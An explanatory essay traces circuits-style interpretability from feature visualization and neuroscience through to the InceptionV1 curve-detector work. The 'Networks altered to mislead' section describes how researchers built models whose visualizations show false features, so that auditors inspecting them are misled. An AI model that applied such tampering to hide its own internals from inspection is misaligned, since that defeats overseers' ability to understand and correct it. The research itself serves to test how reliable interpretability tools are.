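# Where circuits-style interpretability came from: feature visualization, neuroscience and the small part played by theories of agency

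## Neurons in networks and in brains: the background

Circuits-style interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to identify what the units inside a trained neural network represent, and then use the numerical weights between those units to work out the algorithm the network carries out. Researchers began with image classifiers and moved on to language models from 2021. The name comes from a series of articles in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021.

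Circuits-style interpretability takes much of its vocabulary (neurons, circuits, tuning curves) from the study of brains. Some of its motivation comes from worry about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he wants interpretability partly as a way to detect deception and power-seeking. So the field has two plausible intellectual sources, neuroscience and the theory of goals and agents. One has to settle case by case whether either helped to produce the field's results or only shaped how people talk about them.

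### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The usual function in image models is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

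$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron's output, its activation, is 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it.

A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side at the same stage, and its outputs become the next layer's inputs. The weights are set by a training procedure, not by a person. The procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, has 8 layers and 60 million weights, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019). Anyone can print out all the weights, but they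 don't by themselves explain how the network works, which is why interpretability is a research field.

Image networks also use convolutions. A cat may appear anywhere in a photograph, and learning a separate cat detector for each position would be wasteful, so a convolution applies the same small grid of weights at every position. In this setting, "neuron" usually means the one detector, wherever it is applied. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give an example from InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied most. A 5×5 grid of weights links an early curve-detecting neuron to a later one. A positive weight at some place in the grid means that the early neuron's firing at that place excites the later one.

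When a network processes an image, a layer with *n* neurons produces *n* activations, which are the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. To measure how strongly an input activates a direction, we multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results. If three neurons have activations (3, 0, 1), the direction (1, 0, 0) is the first neuron alone and gives 3. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) mixes the first and third neurons and gives 2.6.

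Directions matter because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A combination of neurons may therefore track a single property of the input better than any one neuron does. Features are the properties of the input that a network represents. Olah and colleagues identify them with directions for this reason, although in practice they mostly talk about single neurons.

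Most current language models are transformers, which have a different layout. The model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each token's vector, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes information from those positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and contains ordinary neurons of the kind described above, often with a smoother function in place of the ReLU. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every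 possible next token.

### Recording from one cell at a time

Neurons in a brain signal mostly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. In single-cell recording, a physiologist pushes a fine electrode into the tissue until it picks up the spikes of one cell, then varies the stimulus and measures how often the cell fires.

The classic use of the method is Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. They recorded from forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of white light onto a screen in front of each animal. They looked for each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina (or of the visual field) where light can change the cell's firing. Cells in the retina, and in the relay station between retina and cortex, have round fields with a centre and an opposing surround. In the cortex, Hubel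 and Wiesel classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple", meaning that their fields had excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, with straight boundaries. For many of these cells the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light that just covered the central strip. Light over the whole field had almost no effect, because excitation and inhibition cancelled. Turning the slit more than about 5 to 10 degrees from the best orientation usually cut the response greatly or abolished it.

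A tuning curve graphs that last observation. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, holds everything else fixed, and plots the firing rate against it. The peak marks the preferred angle, and the width of the curve shows how selective the cell is. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, still count tuning functions among the most direct and interpretable descriptions of the neural code in many sensory systems.

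Finding the right stimulus took luck. *The life of the cortical column* recounts a session in 1958 when Hubel and Wiesel had been recording from one cell for several hours. As they slid a black dot into their instrument, the cell suddenly "went off like a machine gun" over the audio monitor. For the remaining 70 cells in the 1962 paper, the "complex" ones, small spots of light often gave no usable map, and a map made with spots did not predict how the cell would respond to other shapes. Hubel and Wiesel therefore tried many shapes by trial and error. They admitted that an experimenter using this method may over- or underestimate how complicated the best stimulus is.

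Hubel and Wiesel also proposed wiring diagrams. If a row of relay cells with round fields all excite one cortical cell, that cell will have an elongated field and prefer a bar lying along the row. If several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly shifted positions all excite one further cell, that cell will respond to the orientation anywhere within a wider area, as complex cells do. These are circuits in very nearly the later sense, because simple detectors feed more elaborate ones. But Hubel and Wiesel inferred the connections from responses and anatomy, and called the diagrams tentative. Researchers studying an artificial network don't need to infer the connections. As Barrett and colleagues point out, they know all the weights and every unit's activity on any input, and they can intervene precisely.

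### One neuron or many

The neuron doctrine was originally the anatomical claim that the nervous system consists of separate cells. A stronger version, described in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, is that the single neuron is also the functional unit. The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave this version its best-known form in 1972, in a paper subtitled "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?".

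Barlow set out five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. The first is that a description of how single nerve cells influence one another is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. This idea leads towards sparse coding, in which a few elements out of a large set describe each input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for. The fifth is that fast firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

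David Marr, a theorist of vision, objected to the first dogma. He agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but he thought that describing the cells leaves out a level of explanation, the theory of what the system computes. The objection applies equally to artificial networks, because one could know every connection in a circuit and still need to work out what problem it solves.

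Barlow's fourth dogma, taken to its limit, implies a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a comic story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. A neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them from a patient, who can then remember the blintzes but not who cooked them. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. Barlow himself thought one cell per percept was too few and preferred a small group of "cardinal" cells, named after church cardinals, who rank below popes and are more numerous.

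The rival idea is the population code: many cells each respond a little differently, and the pattern across all of them identifies the stimulus. Cells in the motor cortex of monkeys illustrate how this can work. Each cell fires most for arm movements in one preferred direction and progressively less as the movement turns away from it, roughly as

$$\text{rate} = b + k\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the movement and the preferred direction, and *b* and *k* are constants for that cell. One such cell says little about where the arm is going, since two quite different movements can produce the same rate. Now give each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, scale the arrow by how far the cell's firing departs from its baseline, and add up all the arrows. The sum points close to the actual direction of movement.

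Evidence from vision doesn't clearly favour either side. Gross and his colleagues found cells in the monkey's temporal lobe that respond selectively to faces and hands, and other researchers often took such cells as evidence for grandmother cells. But even the most selective face cells usually respond more weakly to a variety of faces, and Gross thought a specialised ensemble of cells might represent a particular grandmother.

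Since then neuroscience has shifted considerably towards studying populations of neurons. According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), Saxena and Cunningham proposed a "neural population doctrine" in 2019 to go beyond the old one. One reason for the shift is that many neurons in higher brain areas respond to combinations of task variables (mixed selectivity), which makes their individual tuning curves hard to interpret. Bayones and colleagues describe how researchers can instead treat the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as one vector, and study how that vector moves and along which directions it carries each variable. Mathematically, the space of these vectors is the same object as the activation space of a network layer. Bayones and colleagues regard the single-neuron and population views as complementary, and some researchers still emphasize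 the single cell. *Cellular computation and cognition*, for example, argues that individual cells compute and remember far more than the units in standard network models.

Researchers can delete a neuron from an artificial network and see how its performance changes, which is very hard to do in a brain. In the experiments that Barrett and colleagues review, the neurons most selective for one class of image were not noticeably more important to overall accuracy than the ambiguous ones. Selectivity did correlate with the largest drop in accuracy for any single class, but weakly (about 0.22). A neuron that is easy to describe is therefore not necessarily one that the network depends on, and an account built only from such neurons could miss much of the computation.

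### What a theory of agency is

A theory of agency is an account of what it is to have goals and act on them. The standard example comes from decision theory. An agent has a set of available actions, a probability *P*(*s*) for each state the world might be in, and a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each combination of action and state according to how good the outcome is. Its rule for choosing is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

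$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 7 to an agent whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 40% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 6, so the agent takes the umbrella. At 20%, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 8, so the agent leaves it at home. Other theories of agency address what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about (embedded agency), or when training produces a system that itself searches for good actions (learned optimizers). The umbrella calculation includes no neurons and doesn't specify any other mechanism for making the choice, so it could describe a person, a simple control device or a large table of answers.

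### Three kinds of influence

Outside ideas can enter a piece of research in ways that are easy to run together. The examples that follow are invented.

A *working influence* is an idea or method that researchers used to obtain their result. For example, a team that wants to know how many features a layer contains might borrow a formula from ecology that uses the numbers of species seen only once and only twice to estimate how many species a survey missed. The formula would be a working influence because the team used it to calculate its published estimate.

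A *framing influence* supplies a name, a motive or an analogy. For example, a team might use an ordinary statistical test to remove unimportant weights from a network, call the procedure "natural selection" and open its paper with Darwin. Darwin may well have inspired the project, but the procedure would remove the same weights under any other name.

A *later parallel* is a match that someone notices after researchers have found the result. For example, a team might work out how a network adds two numbers, and a historian might point out the following year that a nineteenth-century calculating machine used the same method.

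Telling these apart requires looking at the method and the dates, since a warm acknowledgement in an introduction is not enough evidence. The classification does not rank importance, because a good analogy can lead people to look in the right place. Image models add a complication. Barrett and colleagues note that the visual system inspired the design of convolutional networks, so a resemblance between such a network and visual cortex may be partly due to the architecture, even if interpretability researchers borrowed nothing.

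### The line of work, 2009–2026

Amodei divides the history into an early period on vision models, from 2014 to 2020, and a later one on language models. The first technical steps came a little before that. The main works are:

- 2009: Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*
- 2013: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*
- 2015: Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, *Inceptionism*
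- 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Feature Visualization*
- 2020–21: the Distill circuits articles, beginning with *Zoom In* and including *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits*
- 2021: Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*
- 2022: Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*; Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*
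- 2023: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity*; Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*
- 2024: Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity*
- 2025: Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*; Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*

Amodei says Anthropic's goal is to have interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

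## Feature visualization: generating the images a neuron responds to

Hubel and Wiesel looked for each cell's best stimulus by trying shapes until one worked. Researchers who know all of a network's weights can instead calculate how to improve the stimulus, a method called feature visualization or activation maximization. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how to change each pixel so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats until a pattern appears. The circuits researchers used these images to help decide what each neuron detects, so a mistake here could carry over into their account of a circuit.

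### Climbing the gradient

The gradient is a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the neuron's activation would rise if that value rose. Where training adjusts the weights, feature visualization leaves them alone and adjusts the image. If *a*(*x*) is the activation on image *x*, and η is a small step size, one step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

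The neuron from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1, has an activation of 4 on inputs 3 and 1. Its gradient is (2, −1). A step of size 0.1 moves the inputs to 3.2 and 0.9, and the activation rises to 4.5. This neuron's gradient stays the same as long as the neuron is active, so the climb could continue forever in a straight line. For a neuron several layers up, the gradient depends on the current image, because changing the pixels switches neurons in the lower layers on and off, so the program recalculates the gradient at every step. The climb can end on a local peak, where no small change increases the activation even though some very different image would activate the neuron more.

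The target can be larger than one neuron. In a convolutional layer, researchers call one detector's activations at all positions a channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made most of their images by maximizing a channel, but they describe several other targets:

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One detector's activation at one position | The pattern, in one place |
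| Channel | One detector's activations over all positions | The pattern, repeated across the image |
| Direction | A weighted sum of several channels | Whatever activates the combination |
| Layer | The sum of the squares of all activations in a layer | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already detects |
| Class logit | The score for one class, before the network turns scores into probabilities | Parts and views of the object |

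To visualize a class, one can maximize either its logit, which is its score before the softmax, or its final probability. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of other classes, so the resulting image may show little of the class itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from the logit, though they mention that the probability may just be harder to optimize.

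### Why the plain method produces noise

The procedure above mostly fails because, although the activation rises, the image fills with fine speckle and stripes that mean nothing to a person. These are high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. In a low-frequency pattern, brightness changes gradually across the image.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute much of the noise in feature visualizations to the stages where a network shrinks its input by skipping positions (strided convolution) or merging neighbouring activations (pooling). When the gradient travels back through these stages, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

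In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues suggest a different cause for the noise. They measured the first-layer edge detectors in four networks and found that the five tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the highest. A neuron in the next layer that uses both kinds may need much larger weights on the high-frequency detectors to make up for their weak signals. Those weights would also multiply the gradient on its way back to the image, so it would change fine detail most. Yosinski and colleagues call this a tentative hypothesis, and neither group claimed to understand the noise fully.

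The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. The neuron does respond to the noise, so it isn't a bug in the optimizer. Researchers remove it because they want to know how the neuron behaves on ordinary pictures.

### The remedies, 2009–2017

Most of the improvements fit into one formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[a(t(x))\big] - \lambda R(x) \Big)$$

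Here *t* is a small random transformation of the image, such as a shift or a rotation, and 𝔼 averages the activation over many such transformations. *R*(*x*) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, weighted by λ. In practice, the program draws a new random transformation at each step, so the averaging happens across steps.

In 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the use of gradient ascent to change an image so that it activates a neuron more strongly, with hardly any penalty on the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman added an L2 penalty in 2013, the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Yosinski and colleagues describe the resulting images, made for the network's final layers, as "slightly discernible".

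Frequency penalties reduce speckle directly. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty is high for speckle and low for smooth shading. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress edges, because edges, like speckle, are high-frequency patterns.

In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka added jitter, shifting the image by a few random pixels before each step. Speckle that activates a neuron only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops activating it after a small shift, while an eye or a wheel still activates it. Over many steps, the updates that produce speckle tend to cancel out, while those that produce an eye add up. Later versions also rotate and rescale the image.

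The same project produced DeepDream, which maximizes the squared activations of a whole layer and usually starts from a photograph instead of noise. The gradient of a squared activation *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so the neurons that already respond most have the most influence on how the image changes. If a cloud slightly activates a detector for dog faces, the cloud gradually turns into a dog's face.

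Yosinski and colleagues worked with a close variant of AlexNet. They alternated gradient steps with corrections that shrank all pixel values, blurred the image, and set to zero any pixel that had a small value or contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of strengths for these corrections and kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles. With these settings they produced images for neurons in every layer. They also released a program that shows a network's activations on live webcam video, and used it to find a channel that responds to human and animal faces, although none of the network's 1,000 classes is for faces.

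A stronger remedy is a learned prior. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can only produce pictures the generator can make. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture are due to the neuron and which to the generator. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce a picture with a high activation, and it has the same trade-off.

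The main technical contribution of the 2017 article was a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a program can adjust the strengths of the waves (the Fourier representation) instead of the pixels. In photographs, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore rescaled them. The program adjusts a number *z* for each wave, and the strength of that wave in the image is *sz*, where *s* is large for slow waves and small for fast ones. If *g* is the gradient with respect to the wave's strength, the chain rule gives

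$$\Delta z = \eta\, s\, g, \qquad \Delta(\text{strength}) = s\,\Delta z = \eta\, s^2 g$$

So with plain gradient steps, a slow wave with *s* = 10 moves 100 times as far as a fast wave with *s* = 1 and the same gradient. They treated colour similarly, since red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Changing the coordinates doesn't move the peaks, but it alters the route of the climb and so can change which peak it reaches. They weren't sure whether the change only speeds up the climb or also steers it away from noise.

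Their full recipe ran for 2,560 steps. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Hubel and Wiesel's search for the best stimulus is an obvious precedent for feature visualization. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, write that the study of single units in networks was "possibly inspired" by research on receptive fields. But feature visualization produces its images by computing a gradient through the network, which a physiologist can't do through connections that nobody has measured. On this evidence, neuroscience influenced how researchers framed the method but didn't supply the technique. Neuroscientists have since borrowed the technique, using images optimized on network models to drive cells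 in the visual cortex of macaques. Theories of agency played no part in the procedure. The formula looks like the rule for maximizing expected utility, but the researcher picks the quantity to maximize, and the network under study doesn't choose between actions.

### Several images for one neuron

One optimized image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. For channel 143 in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the image looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves, so someone who saw only that image would probably call the channel a dog-head detector.

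Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert dealt with this by optimizing several images at once and rewarding them for being different. For each image they calculated a table *G* that records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{\text{positions } p} a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$$

Summing over positions discards where things are in the image and keeps something like its texture. The program maximizes the activation together with a diversity term, which is minus the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of images. For channel 143, some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the best guess became that it responded to fur texture. Photographs supported this guess, and one of those that activated the channel showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Another channel turned out to respond to several sorts of ball. The images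 for neuron 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars, which are hard to describe as one feature.

The term that pushes the images to differ can also introduce unrelated objects, often eyes, and may separate the images in ways that don't match any natural division, such as the one between footballs and tennis balls.

Two later Distill articles built on these images. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined them with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. For a single photograph, this showed what the network detected at each position and how far each detection raised the score for a class. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues collected activations from a million images, arranged similar ones near each other on a flat map, divided the map into a grid, and generated an image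 for the average activation in each cell. Each generated image represents a direction, meaning a combination of neurons, rather than a single neuron, so an atlas gives an overview of the combinations that occur on real pictures.

### Is everything in the image there because it made the neuron fire?

The main argument for optimizing an image instead of looking through photographs is that it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so an eye detector and a face detector may have almost the same top photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that an optimized image avoids this problem because it starts from noise.

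This is only partly true, even in theory. The penalties, the diversity term and any learned prior all affect the image in ways unrelated to the neuron. As Yosinski and colleagues point out, almost every pixel also has a nonzero gradient, so the background fills with patterns that raise the activation by tiny amounts, which is why they clipped weak pixels. An object can appear in the image and contribute hardly anything to the activation.

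Researchers didn't test whether the images help people in practice until long after the method had become popular. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly or weakly. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, a task where guessing would give 50%. Ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimized reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which had been included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people, and hand-picked and random channels gave similar results.

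One could object that the test questions were photographs, which favours photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand networks to know how they behave on natural inputs. That seems right for prediction, but it doesn't settle the causal claim, because someone could pick the right photograph by recognizing a dog without knowing which part of the dog caused the response.

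In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) directly tested the claim that optimized images isolate what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. If optimized images isolate causes, people who have seen them should be good at this task.

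People who had seen optimized images were right 67% of the time. Those who had seen photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and optimized images scored 66% to 67%, and those who had seen no reference images scored 60%. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave about 63%. The optimized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A fixed square is a crude intervention because it may cover more or less than the part that matters, but this limitation applies to every kind of reference image.

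These results also hold for networks other than InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first kind of test on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses, and photographs worked better than optimized images for every network. They note that researchers had tuned the optimization method mostly on InceptionV1, so it may work less well on other networks.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating references with moderately activating images that carried little or no information about the feature. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. The true baseline is therefore above 50% and varies between networks, so a score such as 82% overstates what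 people have understood. Photographs were still more helpful than optimized images in a test without this flaw. Borowski and colleagues had also run a version with a single strongly activating reference and nothing to rule out, in which participants scored 73% with photographs and about 64% with optimized images.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are false. Suppose InceptionV1 has a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the sort of image that turns up during feature visualization, and wired up three more units, which in simplified form compute

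$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \quad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C$$

where *k* is a very large number. On a photograph, *E* is 1, *B* is zero, and *A* behaves exactly like the feather unit. During feature visualization *E* is 0, *C* is zero, and *A* behaves like the doughnut unit. Since the climb starts from noise, the classifier can recognize it from the first step, and the gradient leads to a doughnut all the way. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same image, without changing its accuracy at all.

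A defender of feature visualization can fairly reply that nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 used in the Distill articles. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such tampering may rarely be plausible, though they think the possibility rules the method out for a regulator auditing a company's model. Their second experiment used an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated an image for each output class and compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those produced by photographs. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third.

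This is the more worrying result for circuits research because it suggests that an optimized image can produce a high activation through a different path in the network than a photograph does. But the experiment covers only output classes. Circuits researchers mostly studied channels in earlier layers, where the paths have fewer stages in which they could diverge, and the experiment doesn't show whether images optimized for those channels have the same problem.

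Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on how well a neuron's activation can be predicted from the inputs that activate it most and least. Suppose two neurons each take a single input between 0 and 1, and each has an activation of 0 at the low end and 1 at the high end. The first stays near 0 until the input is almost 1, while the second jumps to nearly 1 straight away. They have the same best and worst inputs but respond very differently to nearly everything in between. For neural networks in general, Geirhos and colleagues showed that no method of predicting a neuron's activation from its best and worst images can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between its lowest and highest activation. This is a demanding standard because the guarantee has to hold for every possible input, including unnatural images. The theorems rule out such a guarantee, but they don't show that the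 image for a typical neuron is misleading.

Several replies to this criticism existed before it appeared. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a "completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and they checked their guesses against photographs, as with the dog fur and the spoon. Optimization can also show things that a search through photographs can't easily show, such as how an image would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well.

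Optimized images sometimes also show features that are missing from the photographs a neuron responds to most. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responds most strongly to dogs' faces but also responds to flowers. Its top nine photographs showed no flowers, but traces of them appear in the optimized images.

The critics don't reject the method either. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they point out that people can manipulate a network's top photographs as well. An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems gives the same advice on the grounds that researchers kept adjusting the procedure until the images made sense to them, which makes the images poor evidence that the neurons make sense. An optimized image can suggest that a neuron detects curves, but confirming this takes some other kind of measurement.

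### Newer versions and tests

Researchers have continued to improve the images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the strength of each wave fixed and adjusts only its phase, or how far it is shifted. This keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of a photograph, without needing a learned generator. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people did the covered-square task with MACO images, images from the 2017 method or no visualization. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly affected how often they chose correctly. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a method that steers the image towards the statistics of real photographs. In its study of 58 people, the median similarity score for its images was more than 0.2 higher than for those of earlier methods on one measure.

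Better images may still give people too much confidence. Colin and colleagues showed participants a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, then asked them to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph. Among the six networks studied, participants described DINOv2's features most confidently but scored lowest at locating them. Because everyone saw optimized images and photographs together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

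*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to a diffusion image generator, which turns noise into a picture over many steps. It targets features rather than single neurons, and finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network used to find meaningful directions. One feature was most often active around three different steps. At two of these, the optimized images clearly showed a human figure, as the dataset examples did, but at the third they were plain.

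*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes both optimized images and the photographs that activate a feature most for showing only a few extreme cases. It proposes describing a feature by how it changes the whole distribution of natural images, including the many that activate it only moderately.

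## Circuits in an image model: reading algorithms from weights

Even when researchers know what a neuron detects, they have to look at the weights to learn how the network computes it. They had long inspected the first-layer weights of image networks, because each of those weights multiplies a pixel value, so that a neuron's weights together form a small picture. A weight in a deeper layer connects two neurons, and a value such as 0.3 is uninformative until one knows what both neurons respond to. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) therefore describes the work as two difficult steps, understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights between them. His team at OpenAI used each neuron's feature visualization as its name, much as a programmer gives a variable a readable name.

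### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In 2020 Olah and colleagues put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." Features correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." People can rigorously study and understand circuits too.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues call this universality.

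A circuit in this sense is a piece of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. The ones they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. If the features are single neurons, the weights are simply the network's own. If they are directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ in neighbouring layers, and *W* is the table of weights between the layers, the weight between them is

$$w = n_1 W n_2^{\mathsf T}$$

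This sums all the weights between the two layers, scaling each one by its two neurons' contributions to $n_1$ and $n_2$.

Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state strong claims that might be wrong, as an early version of cell theory had done. They had the least evidence for their claim of universality, and they called that evidence anecdotal. They didn't think circuits research would collapse if universality were false, but researchers would have to start again with each new network and would be able to study only a few important ones.

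### Ten curve detectors, tested with images

The main test case was a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four come from responses to stimuli: feature visualization, photographs from the dataset, synthetic images, and rotated images. The other three come from the weights: how the network builds the detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can write a working replacement.

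In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined the stimulus evidence in detail, focusing on a neuron labelled 3b:379. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term, so the neuron probably doesn't respond about equally to several unrelated things. But a neuron that responds most strongly to a curve could still respond to something else at lower activations, so they also looked at its responses to photographs.

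The neuron fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. The photographs that activate it most contain curves like the one in its visualization, and those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat or at the wrong angle. Many of the top photographs show clocks, so one might suspect a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. Before the ReLU, the contribution of earlier neuron *i* is exactly

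$$c_i = w_i a_i$$

They then generated an image from the largest contributions for each photograph, and these images showed curves.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels matched the activations well. Some images he had labelled as having no curve activated the neuron, and their contribution images often showed a faint curve. He plausibly missed these curves when labelling, but the evidence for them comes from the same network whose behaviour is in question.

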